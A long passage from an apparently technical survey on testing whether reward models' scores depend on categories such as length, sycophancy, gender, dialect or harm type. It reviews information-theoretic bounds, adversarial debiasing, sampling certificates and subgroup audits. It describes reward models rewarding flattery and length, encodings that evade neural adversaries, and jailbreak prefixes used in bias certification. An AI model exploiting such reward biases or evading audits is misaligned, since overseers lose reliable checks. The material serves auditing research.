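where X is the input and Z its representation. It holds because Z depends on the category only through the input. They replace the first term on the right with something at least as large and the second with something at most as large. If the auxiliary networks in this calculation are poor, the bound becomes looser but remains valid. The calculation requires a representation with random noise, however, and an ordinary reward model has none. They also found that doubling the second term worked better in practice. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the quantity that their training minimises can then fall below the true mutual information.

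Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, apply a different upper bound to reward models. Their method, DIR, targets features such as length that influence scores without making a response better. It uses a quantity called CLUB (contrastive log-ratio upper bound). If H is the reward model's hidden state, C the unwanted attribute and C′ the attribute of another example chosen at random, then

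CLUB(q) = E[log q(C|H)] − E[log q(C′|H)].

CLUB measures how much more probability an estimator q assigns to the actual attribute than to a random one. If q matches the true probabilities, CLUB is at least as large as the mutual information between H and C. The model computes its preference from H, so the preference can carry no more information about C than H does.

In practice q is a small neural network, and the guarantee depends on how good it is. A little algebra gives the exact error:

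CLUB(q) − I(H; C) = E[KL(p(c) ‖ q(c|H))] − E[KL(p(c|H) ‖ q(c|H))].

CLUB is therefore an upper bound exactly when q's predictions are at least as close, on this measure of distance, to the true probabilities as to the overall frequencies of the attribute. If q makes the same prediction for every input, CLUB's two terms cancel and CLUB is zero, so it isn't an upper bound when the true mutual information is above zero. This happens in the spread example if q is the best logistic estimator on the raw score, so a CLUB of zero doesn't establish independence. The estimator that uses the squared score gives a CLUB of 4.3 bits, although the mutual information can't exceed one bit, so a large CLUB doesn't measure how much information there is.

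Li and colleagues try to keep the estimator accurate by improving it at each training step before they update the reward model to reduce its preference loss plus the CLUB penalty. They also acknowledge that the bound depends on the estimator's quality. But their appendix states the bound for any estimator, while the proof establishes it only for the true probabilities and then substitutes the learned ones. Relying on DIR therefore requires much the same assumption as relying on a failed adversary, namely that the small network has detected nearly all of the dependence on the category.

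The experimental results are good for some attributes and modest for length. The length estimator uses the difference between two responses' hidden states to predict whether the preferred one is longer. On RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with DIR. The remaining correlation rules out independence, although some of it may be justified if the longer answers are better. A language model trained with the DIR reward model wrote answers averaging 679 tokens, compared with 754 before this training.

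A penalty ten times as strong raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard items from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy items, where simple cues are often enough to find the better answer.

To test sycophancy, Li and colleagues inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right" into part of the training data, mostly in preferred responses. They then added it to the rejected responses in a test set to see whether it would mislead the models. In the most heavily altered training data, 80% of the examples contained the sentence, and 70% of those had it in the preferred response. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% on unaltered test pairs to 79.7% on the misleading ones. With DIR, it fell from 87.2% to 86.2%. In one setting with less heavily altered data, InfoRM, a method that compresses the hidden state without targeting a particular attribute, did slightly better than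 DIR on the misleading pairs.

The format experiment added a small number of training pairs labeled as if annotators preferred bold text or lists. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Deleting the added pairs instead gave 49.0% and 52.5% but lowered accuracy on other tests. As with the near-even StereoSet totals, a rate near 50% can result from opposite preferences that cancel out.

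Penalising length and sycophancy together weakened the effect on each. With 40% of the sycophancy data altered, the correlation with length was 0.481 for an ordinary reward model, 0.424 with only the length penalty and 0.445 with both penalties. Accuracy on the misleading sycophancy pairs was 82.6% for the ordinary model, 88.6% with only the sycophancy penalty and 84.4% with both. A result for one attribute may not hold when a developer penalises more attributes.

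### An adversary with a different target

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that doesn't need a list of unwanted attributes. It divides the hidden state into a "causal" part, which the reward model uses to compute its score, and a "non-causal" part, which the score ignores and which is meant to collect everything irrelevant, such as length and flattery. The adversary tries to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, and training pushes the network to make this impossible.

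Even if this adversary is the best possible, its failure shows only that the non-causal part contains no information about preferences. The causal part may still contain information about length. For example, the adversary would fail if the non-causal part were pure noise and the causal part held all the information, including length. Other terms in the training objective discourage this outcome but don't rule it out.

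The adversary seems to help in practice. Yang and colleagues grouped answers to mathematics problems by length and compared the average normalised score in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 with the full method and 0.13 without the adversary. It was 0.09 with the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which explicitly targets length. They also trained reward models on dialogue data in which a stock opening phrase appeared mostly in preferred responses. On similarly altered test data, an ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data, while the drop for CausalRM was 1.7 points. These gains in robustness are useful, but the length result compares only averages, and Yang and colleagues chose both tested attributes in advance.

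### Many strong adversaries

A developer could use many adversaries instead of relying on one. If twenty strong adversaries of different kinds, all trained from scratch on the finished model, fail to predict the category, a large hidden dependence seems unlikely. This argument is reasonable, and its strength depends on whether those adversaries would have detected such a dependence if it existed.

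An adversary's failure is weak evidence of independence if that adversary has never succeeded anywhere. Testers can check whether their adversaries are able to detect dependence by running them on an ordinary reward model, or by adding a known dependence to the scores and seeing how small it can be before the adversaries miss it. Elazar and Goldberg's attacker reached 64.5% on race in the ordinary sentiment network, so a later result of 50% from the same attacker would have been informative.

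The reply works best when the adversaries read only the score. A score is a single number, which a tester can round to, for example, 50 possible values. The best adversary is then a table that gives the share of inputs in each category for each value. With enough examples, the tester can fill in this table accurately and support the missing premise directly, at least for the rounded score. A hidden state of thousands of numbers has far too many possible values for such a table, so for hidden states the premise remains a judgement about how good the available methods are.

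Each adversary gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and several together give the largest of those bounds. Adding adversaries therefore never produces an upper bound, and if all twenty fail, the lower bound is still zero. If the adversaries are similar, their failures also aren't independent evidence. In the spread example, twenty logistic adversaries on the raw score would all fail for the same reason.

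Adversaries also can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Suppose a representation contains 40 numbers that are each 0 or 1 and look like coin flips, but the input is in category B exactly when an odd number of a certain 20 of them are 1. Any 19 of those 20 numbers reveal nothing about the category. Neural networks trained by gradient descent usually fail at problems like this, whereas a standard method for solving linear equations would find the rule from about 50 labelled examples. A reward model is unlikely to develop this code by accident, but training it against neural networks favours encodings that are hard for neural networks to decode.

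An adversary's failure is most informative if the adversary resembles whatever will later use the scores. In the spread example, the logistic adversary found nothing, yet reinforcement learning on the same scores would favour category B, because it responds to the exponential of the score. A logistic adversary on the raw score cannot represent that exponential. A tester who knows how a developer will use the scores could give the adversary the exponential as an extra input.

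If a developer retrains the reward model every time a new adversary succeeds and stops when they all fail, the final model has been selected to defeat those particular adversaries. Their failure is then weak evidence for much the same reason as the failure of the original training adversary. An outside tester could avoid this by withholding some adversaries until the reward model is final and publishing the result whatever it is.

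## What a finite number of tests can bound

An adversary can examine only the inputs a tester gives it, and no tester can try every possible input. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, put the number of possible prompts at about 10^10,000 for a language model that reads up to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A claim about all inputs therefore has to rest on tests of a tiny fraction of them.

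### Functions that agree on every test

Suppose a tester tries a finite set S of inputs and finds no sign that the score depends on the category. Let r be a function that gives exactly these scores and ignores the category everywhere. Now define a second function:

- r′(x) = r(x) if x is in S or belongs to category A
- r′(x) = r(x) + 1 for every other input.

The two functions agree on every test, but r′ depends on the category almost everywhere else. The test results alone can't show which function the reward model computes. This is true no matter how many inputs the tester tries or how cleverly the tester chooses them, as long as some inputs remain untested.

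Nobody would expect training to produce r′, which treats the tested inputs as special cases. But a network needs only one extra neuron to depend on the category in a small region and nowhere else. Consider

r(x, c) = x + ReLU(50x + c − 50),

where x is a legitimate feature between 0 and 1, such as the level of detail, c is 0 or 1 depending on the category, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If c = 0, the expression in brackets is never positive, so the score is just x. If c = 1, the expression becomes positive once x exceeds 0.98, and the extra score rises from 0 at that point to 1 at x = 1.

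If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the category affects the score of 2% of inputs. A tester who draws 100 random values of x and compares the scores for c = 0 and c = 1 misses all of these with probability 0.98^100, or 13%. If the tester ignores score differences of up to 0.5, the chance of missing the problem rises to 37%. The average difference over all inputs is only 0.01, and the best possible adversary would guess the category correctly from a single score 51% of the time. But the affected inputs have the highest scores, and later training pushes a language model toward them.

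Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that deliberately changes its model after an audit while keeping the audited answers the same. Suppose a lender rejects all 200 applicants in one group and everyone in another. An auditor queries a random 100 of the 200 and correctly estimates that the acceptance rates are equal. The lender could then switch to a model that accepts the other 100. Every audited answer would stay the same, but the difference in acceptance rates would rise from 0 to 50 percentage points. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if all the models that agree with its answers have nearly the same difference in rates. A random sample can measure the current model accurately without meeting this standard.

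### What random pairs establish

Random sampling works if the reward model is fixed before the tester draws the sample. The function r′ is not a counterexample, because it could be constructed only after the tested inputs were known. If it had been fixed in advance, it would have failed on one of the first random pairs.

Suppose a tester draws n matched pairs independently from a stated distribution, and a fraction p of all pairs in that distribution are violations. The chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound

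p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean pairs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean run would happen at most about 5% of the time. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or the complexity of its function. One violation among the 3,000 pairs would raise the bound to 0.16%.

A claim about several categories needs more pairs per category. If 19 categories each had a violation rate of 0.1%, each would have a 5% chance of passing a test with 3,000 pairs. The chance that at least one passed would be 62% if the tests were independent. To keep the total risk of a false claim at 5%, the tester can allow each category a risk of 5%/19, or 0.26%. This takes about 5,940 clean pairs per category, or 113,000 in total.

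| Violation rate to rule out | Clean pairs for one category | For each of 19 categories | For each of 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 590 | 990 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,940 | 9,900 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 59,400 | 99,000 |

The number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of categories, so adding a category takes few extra pairs. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many pairs, and no finite number of pairs brings it to zero.

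The bound limits how often violations occur but not how large they are. A reward model could give one category 50 extra points on one input in 2,000 and still satisfy a bound of 0.1%. The bound also fails if a developer keeps retraining until a version passes. A version with a violation rate of 0.1% passes a 3,000-pair test 5% of the time, so if 14 such versions are each tested on fresh pairs, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. Reusing the same pairs is worse, as is reusing the same adversaries.

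### Searches that find nothing

Testers often look for violations with a search that uses earlier results to choose each input. A good search may find a violation that random sampling would miss, and a single violation disproves exact invariance. But a failed search doesn't provide a violation rate. The 3/n bound assumes that every random pair has the same chance p of exposing a violation. In a search, that chance also depends on how the method chooses inputs, and the tester usually doesn't know how good those choices are. Chaudhary and colleagues also note that adversarial attacks can show that a problem exists but don't quantify the risk.

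A search that follows gradients fails on the one-neuron example. The difference between the scores for c = 1 and c = 0 is exactly zero for every x up to 0.98, so its slope there is zero too. A search that starts at x = 0.5 and tries to increase the difference therefore stays at x = 0.5 and tests the same point at every step.

A search can still help the tester decide where to sample. Suppose its results lead the tester to suspect values of x above 0.9. In the one-neuron example, 20 random pairs from that region would miss the dependence only about 1% of the time. If a different model passed 300 random pairs there, the tester could conclude with about 95% confidence that its violation rate in the region is below 1%. Since the region contains 10% of inputs, it would then add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The tester would still need to sample the other 90% of inputs separately.

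Auditors can also get bounds from actively chosen queries if they restrict what the bound covers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for doing this on a fixed pool of labelled texts. It uses constrained optimisation to calculate an interval for a fairness measure.

### Comparing different texts

For categories such as types of harm, testers usually have no matched pairs, so they have to compare the scores of texts in category A with those of different texts in category B. They want an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two score distributions, because it would limit the accuracy of every possible adversary.

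*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that no useful bound exists for continuous scores without further assumptions. Any method whose upper bound is correct at least 95% of the time for all distributions must return the worst possible value, 1, at least 95% of the time. This holds for any sample size, even if the two distributions are identical.

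A simplified version of the argument divides the range of scores into a billion cells. An "even" reward model spreads the scores from both categories uniformly over all the cells. A "coded" one assigns a random half of the cells to A and the rest to B, and each category's scores land only in its own cells. The coded model's scores reveal the category completely, so the distance is 1.

Suppose the tester collects 1,000 scores from each category. Under either model, the chance that any two of the 2,000 scores share a cell is about 0.2%. If none do, the tester can't tell the two models apart, because the data don't show whether the two categories ever use the same cells. A valid method has to return 1 for the coded model, so it will also return 1 for the even model. The same argument works for more scores if the cells are smaller.

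Lower bounds are much easier to obtain, as they are for mutual information. The tester can pick an event, such as a score above 1, and compare how often it happens in each category.

A trained reward model is unlikely to encode a category this finely. Assuming that the score distributions are smooth would rule it out, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption. Real scores also have limited precision, so the theorem for continuous scores doesn't strictly apply to them. A 16-bit score, for example, can take at most 65,536 values. For K possible values, Hore and Barber cite results that testers need on the order of K^(2/3) samples to distinguish identical distributions from clearly different ones, and more than K/log K to estimate the distance between them reliably. For 16-bit scores, these are about 1,600 and 5,900, ignoring constant factors. Rounding the scores to fewer possible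 values would reduce both.

Hore and Barber's solution is to add the same kind of random noise to every score before comparing the distributions. They can then calculate upper and lower bounds without making assumptions about the distributions. The upper bound limits what an adversary could learn from the noisy scores, but the original scores may still differ in ways that the noise hides.

Exact matched pairs avoid the problem because each pair shows whether changing the category changed the score. If the scores differ in a fraction δ of pairs, the total variation distance between the two versions' score distributions is at most δ. In the one-neuron example, the violation rate is 2% and the distance is 1.96%. The bound fails if the tester treats nearly equal scores as identical. A reward model could end its scores in an even digit for A and an odd digit for B, which would reveal the category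 even though every pair differed by less than 0.01.

### Testing among responses of equal quality

Conditional independence is harder to test than plain independence. A permutation test for plain independence shuffles the category labels many times and checks whether the real labels predict the score better than the shuffled ones. It controls the rate of false alarms whatever the distribution of scores.

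*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that nothing comparable exists for independence given a continuous variable, such as a finely measured quality. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which score and category are independent given quality. Then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time when they are dependent given quality, so it detects dependence no better than a test that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random 5% of the time.

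The proof starts with a reward model that favours category A among responses of equal quality, and rounds its scores to three decimals. It then changes each response's quality measurement very slightly by writing the score into its digits from the tenth decimal place onwards. Anyone who knows the changed quality exactly also knows the score, so the category adds no information about the score, and the two are conditionally independent given the changed quality. But the changed data are almost identical to the original, so a test that reported dependence before will usually report it again, this time wrongly. The full proof also covers tests that react to tiny changes.

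This limit disappears if quality has only a few levels, like the three severity grades in PKU-SafeRLHF, because a tester can then run a permutation test within each level and combine the results. But responses with the same grade can still differ in quality. If the "moderate" responses about violence are usually worse than the "moderate" responses about privacy, a good reward model will score them lower and fail the test.

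Shah and Peters also offer a test that works when quality is continuous. To apply it to a reward model, one would predict both the score and the category from quality, then check whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions are accurate enough, an assumption that is easier to judge than one about the shape of an entire distribution. But it detects only an average association, so it can miss opposite preferences that cancel out.

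### Failing to find a difference

A tester who finds no significant difference between two categories may have too little data. Suppose the scores in 50 matched pairs differ by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.09 to 0.19, which includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. But a true difference of 0.15 would also fit the data.

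An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the difference is larger than a chosen tolerance, which the data must then reject. With a tolerance of 0.1, a common procedure checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. Here the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so the test doesn't establish equivalence. If 2,000 pairs gave the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.03 to 0.07. The tester could then conclude that the difference is real but within the tolerance.

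The choice of tolerance needs a justification. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises the implicit assumption in benchmarks of counterfactual pairs that the changed attribute causes every difference in output. Language models' outputs also change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, so the paper uses paraphrases as a baseline. A tester could set the tolerance by measuring how much paraphrases change a reward model's score. But that tolerance would be too large for an erratic model, and a small bias that always favours the same group can matter more than larger changes in random directions.

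*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) shows how these distinctions affect an audit. The researchers tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, making five kinds of change to prompts, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to responses, such as synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation. For each pair of responses, they calculated the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred one before and after the change. A permutation test randomly reversed the signs of the differences to see how large an average drop could arise by chance. A model failed only if its drop was statistically significant, after correction for the number of tests, and exceeded a chosen margin.

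Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of change in the chat part of RM-Bench. But their results table marks significant drops on both for only 15 models, and on at least one for 22. Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble.

Passing this audit is weak evidence of robustness, because the null hypothesis is that the change has no effect. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 passed all ten tests, although translation lowered its probabilities by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Qwen3-8B failed the translation test with a smaller drop of 0.14. This may be because the correction for multiple tests uses a different threshold for each model.

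The audit also counts only drops as failures. Markdown formatting raised the probabilities of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by 0.49 standard deviations, which is one of the larger formatting effects in the table but not a failure under this test. The test suits Zang and colleagues' aim of finding models that become less reliable, but a test of independence from format would have to count changes in both directions.

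The measured weaknesses seem to matter in later training. Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones. They used each to train one language model on clean data and another on altered data, and GPT-4o compared the two models' answers. The model trained on altered data won less often when the reward model's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation would probably be weaker across all 26 models, since these ten came from the extremes. The audit can only reveal failures, although the *Reward Auditor* abstract says the method lays a foundation for systems that are "verifiably safe".

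### Certificates for sampled prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues do provide a bound, but it applies to language models' answers rather than reward models' scores. Their method, LLMCert-B, starts with prompts that differ only in a demographic word. It adds the same random prefix to each prompt, collects the model's answers, and uses an automatic detector to classify the set of answers as biased or unbiased. After 50 random prefixes, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives 95% confidence bounds on the probability of an unbiased result.

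The tests used 250 sets of prompts about gender and 48 about race, with three kinds of prefix: random tokens, mixed and altered versions of known jailbreaks (texts designed to defeat safety training), and a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. Without a prefix, Mistral-7B gave unbiased answers to all the gender prompts, but with mixed jailbreaks, the average lower and upper bounds on its probability of an unbiased result were 22% and 42%. GPT-4's answers were unbiased 99.9% of the time with the main jailbreak in its original form, so testing only that version would have missed the weakness found with mixed jailbreaks, where its average bounds were 80% and 96%.

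Many of the other results were ranges of 93% to 100%, the best that 50 samples allow. Even if all 50 answers are unbiased, up to 7% of the prefixes could still produce biased ones. Each certificate also has a 5% risk of error, so for one model and one kind of prefix, an average of up to about 12 of the 250 gender certificates could be wrong.

Each certificate covers one set of prompts and one distribution of prefixes. Chaudhary and colleagues describe it as a statement about average behaviour, not the worst case. The certificate also depends on the detector, which matched human judgements of gender bias in 76% of cases. Some models passed by refusing to answer, which counts as unbiased. *Lumos* (2025), a later certification framework, uses a similar specification, which adds a random prefix to a set of counterfactual prompts and has a judge evaluate the responses.

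The sampling method would work well for reward models. The tester can subtract one score from the other and compare the difference with the tolerance, so the test needs no bias detector. Scoring a text also takes less compute than generating an answer, so sampling thousands of pairs is practical. A reward model that gave every text the same score would pass, just as refusals do here, so the test would need a separate check that the model still predicts human preferences.

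### When a finite test is enough

The function r′ was possible because nothing restricted the reward model's outputs on untested inputs. If the tester knows enough about the reward model's functional form, a finite test can determine whether it is independent of the category on every input.

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies how a person could check whether a robot has suitable goals. It assumes that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of k features that the person also knows. Each query then gives one linear equation for the weights, so at most k suitable queries determine every weight exactly.

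Suppose a score has the form w₁ · quality + w₂ · length + w₃ · category, with no constant term. The tester makes three queries:

| Quality | Length | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The weights must be 2.0 for quality, 0.3 for length and 0 for category. Changing only the category therefore never changes an input's score, even for the infinitely many combinations that nobody tested. The three measurements are part of this proof.

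The conclusion depends on the model having the assumed form. A tester who wrongly assumed that the one-neuron model was linear and queried it only at values of x below 0.98 would also calculate a weight of zero for the category.

Brown and colleagues extend the approach to robots that only reveal which of two routes they prefer. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights. In a small grid world where a robot has to reach a goal without entering water, two questions were enough to verify any robot that acts on a reward of the assumed form. In a driving simulation with artificial preferences, a six-question test classified every reward function correctly. A pilot test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate.

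They call the linear form with shared features their biggest assumption, but point out that the features can come from a deep network with a linear last layer. Many reward models have such a layer. If the hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, a tester who can read it needs at most 4,096 suitable queries to work out the last layer's weights, or 4,097 if the layer adds a constant. Knowing the weights doesn't establish that the score is independent of the category, because the category can affect the hidden state in unknown ways. In the three-query example, by contrast, the tester knew which feature would change with the category.

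Yan and Zhang show more generally how the number of queries depends on what the auditor already knows. If the model is one of N known yes-or-no classifiers, a manipulation-proof audit with error at most ε needs at most a constant times ln(N)/ε² queries. For a thousand candidates and an error of 0.1, this is about 700, ignoring the constant. A network with 8 billion 16-bit weights also belongs to a finite set, with 2^(128 billion) members. If its score only had to produce a yes-or-no decision, the same formula would give about 10^15 queries for an error of 0.01. Fewer might be enough, but knowing only the network's size does not make the audit practical.

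## Categories that nobody tested

All the bounds so far concern a category that a tester has named. *GUARD*'s abstract lists 19 types of harm, but the phrase "category-independent" doesn't specify a category. Taken literally, it would mean that the score is independent of every category, which isn't true of any useful reward model.

### Why every useful score depends on something

Suppose the score takes more than one value on some distribution of inputs. Then there is a number t such that some inputs score above t and others do not. Let C be 1 for the inputs that score above t and 0 for the rest. C is a label attached to each input, which is all that a category has to be, and

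P(R > t | C = 1) = 1, while P(R > t | C = 0) = 0.

The score therefore depends on C. If half of the inputs score above t, the score carries a full bit of information about C. Only a constant score is independent of every category, and a constant score cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones, so a useful reward model can be independent of some categories but not all.

Comparing only responses of equal quality avoids this problem only for a perfect reward model, whose score is an exact function of quality. Such a model gives all these responses the same score, so the score is independent of every category among them. Otherwise, some responses of equal quality get different scores, and the score depends on the category of responses that scored high compared with others of equal quality.

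Nobody would choose to protect a category defined by the score itself. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) similarly notes that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, and describes a demand for fairness to that group as overfitting. Unfairness to such a group, defined after the fact, does not reveal a fault. But many ordinary categories correlate with quality, so a reward model that scores quality cannot be completely independent of them either.

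A score that responds only to quality still depends on every category in which good responses are more or less common, and this dependence is not a fault in the reward model. Suppose 70% of responses that cite a source are good, compared with 50% of the others, and the reward model gives a high score to 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. Responses with a source then get a high score 16 percentage points more often. The same calculation applies to responses with correct spelling, responses from a newer language model, or responses in a language that the language model writes well.

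A developer can still claim that a reward model is independent of listed categories that should not affect its scores, such as the characteristics that discrimination law protects. That claim is meaningful and testable, but it does not cover features missing from the list, and it may not cover combinations of the listed features.

### Combinations of tested categories

The earlier example with two fair coins also shows why combinations matter. Suppose the score is 1 exactly when coins A and B differ (A XOR B). The score is independent of each coin alone, because the other coin is still fair, but the two coins together determine it.

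A stronger adversary would not help here, because even the best possible one guesses A or B individually with only 50% accuracy. The dependence appears only if someone trains an adversary to guess the combination of A and B, which it would get right half the time with the score and a quarter of the time without it.

Kearns and colleagues give a version with people, in which a classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, it accepts half of the people of each sex and half of the people of each race, but no black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

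The 19 harm labels form 524,287 combinations of one or more labels. Testing each single label, all 171 pairs and all 969 triples takes 1,159 tests. If each label applied independently half the time, a score that was 1 when an odd number of four particular labels applied, and 0 otherwise, would pass all 1,159 tests even though those four labels determine it.

Nobody expects a reward model to compute exactly such a rule, but weaker interactions between attributes do occur. Kearns and colleagues report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar subgroup violations on real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their targets for single attributes but not for combinations. One of those methods was adversarial debiasing, which GUARD adapts to reward models.

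### Searching a large family of subgroups

Testing all these combinations takes a manageable amount of data. With about 18,400 random inputs, a tester can estimate the share of all inputs that carry a given combination of labels and score above a cut-off, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence. Estimating this share for all 524,287 combinations at once, with the same margin and confidence, takes about 84,300 inputs.

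Estimates of this kind reveal little about rare combinations. Kearns and colleagues allow for this in their definition of subgroup fairness, which multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The product must not exceed a tolerance γ. An audit based on this definition can miss severe unfairness to small groups. With γ = 0.01, a classifier can pass while accepting 50% of people overall and nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population, because the product is only 0.005.

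Computation is the harder problem. A computer can check half a million combinations one by one, but 100 labels would give about 10^30 combinations. Kearns and colleagues therefore asked whether an auditor could find the worst-treated subgroup without checking them all.

They proved that this is essentially the same problem as predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes. If a subgroup has an unusual acceptance rate, knowing who belongs to it helps predict who gets accepted. In the example with race and gender, the rule "everyone except black women gets accepted" is right 75% of the time, while any rule based on race or gender alone is right 50% of the time. Conversely, a rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a subgroup with an unusual rate. Learning theorists call this weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because no rule in the family has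 to be perfect, and "weak" because the learner only has to do somewhat better than chance.

Because of this link, known results about the difficulty of learning also apply to auditing. Under standard complexity assumptions, there are populations for which no efficient algorithm can always complete the audit, even for simple families of subgroups, such as those defined by having several attributes at once. Under cryptographic assumptions, there can be hidden dependences that no efficient test can detect.

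But these are worst-case results, and machine learning often succeeds on problems that are hard in the worst case. The same link lets an auditor use any ordinary learning method to look for unfair subgroups. Kearns and colleagues built a training procedure in which a Learner adjusts the classifier and an Auditor looks for the subgroup the classifier treats worst. They proved that one version reaches the best fair solution in a reasonable number of steps if both players can solve their learning problems perfectly. Their experiments used a simpler version, with linear regression in place of perfect solutions. On a dataset about communities and crime, it approximately equalised false positive rates across every subgroup definable by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes and a cut-off.

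An auditor can prove that an unfair subgroup exists by finding one, because anyone can then check its acceptance rate. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such subgroup exists, just as an adversary's failure doesn't prove that a reward model is independent of a category. The search also covers only subgroups defined by recorded attributes. If the data include race and gender but not dialect, the auditor can at best detect unfairness towards a dialect through that dialect's correlation with race or gender.

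### Dependence on unlisted features

A reward model can do well on one attribute and still show clear disparities on others. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li and colleagues studied nine reward models, including ArmoRM-8B, which was close to neutral between pronouns on Winogender. They used PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from around the world gave details about themselves and rated language models' answers. For each group of users, they measured how often a reward model ranked two answers in the same order as the user did.

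ArmoRM-8B's agreement rate differed by 2.3 percentage points between the genders with the highest and lowest rates, which was not statistically significant. The gaps for religion (8.4 points), location (5.6) and ethnicity (4.5) were all significant. Differences by ethnicity were significant for all nine models, by religion and location for eight, and by gender for only four. A developer who tested only gender would have missed the differences by religion, location and ethnicity.

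The largest gap in agreement between any two groups tends to be bigger when there are many small groups, and one model's 10.1-point gap for religion could easily have arisen by chance. Unequal agreement also doesn't show that a reward model's score depends on a category. If two groups prefer different answers, no single ranking can agree fully with both, even if the reward model has no information about who is asking.

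In a second test, Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then compared the average reward scores. Answers from a male perspective averaged −5.57, those from a female perspective −5.47, and those from a non-binary perspective −6.02. Comparing only the male and female perspectives would have shown a difference of 0.10 and missed one about five times as large. Non-religious perspectives averaged −6.33 and Buddhist ones −7.23. The language models may have written better answers for some groups than for others, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the group.

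Li and colleagues also propose a fix, FaRM, which trains a reward model to give equal scores to responses that represent different groups. On one model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the score on difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 84.9 to 73.9. The method needs responses labelled by group, so a developer cannot apply it directly to a group that nobody has listed.

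Testers can easily leave dialect off their list of categories. Mire and colleagues compared two English dialects and got mixed results on human-written texts. They also tested whether dialect affects a reward model's ability to recognise the better of two responses. When they used rules to convert the prompt and both responses into African American Language, all 17 models became less accurate. The average drop was four percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models.

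One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly preferred the response that refused. After conversion to African American Language, which turned the question into "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the response that gave a PIN. Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of African American Language in preference data partly explains this. They also assume that people would still prefer the same responses after the conversion, which they checked only on a limited number of examples.

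They then kept the prompt in African American Language and changed only the dialect of the response. All 17 models scored the mainstream English version higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. An offset between prompts cannot explain this result, because both versions answer the same prompt. Training a language model on these scores would encourage it to reply in mainstream English to people who write in African American Language. Some of the effect may come from the unnatural wording that the conversion rules produce.

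A category can also enter a text in a form the tester did not consider. According to Demir and colleagues, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding "I am a woman." before otherwise identical responses changes reward models' preferences. A filter that hides "he" and "she" would leave this sentence untouched, and a test that swaps pronouns would not detect its effect.

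Other unlisted dependences involve the wording or form of a text rather than groups of people. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the wording or form of test items for reward models in ways that should not affect which response is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explains that some of these changes apply only to prompts about code, mathematics or safety. Even minor changes made leading reward models substantially less accurate. In some cases, the models did significantly worse than random guessing, which means the change systematically led them to prefer the worse response.

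Wu and colleagues then trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases, which also made the models more robust to other kinds of changes. This is good evidence that training on one kind of change can help with kinds left out of the training, but it only roughly halved the loss of accuracy on the difficult chat items. In the limitations section of *reWordBench*, they acknowledge that "there are always more varieties" to try, and that they have no strict guarantee that the machine-written paraphrases preserve the meaning.

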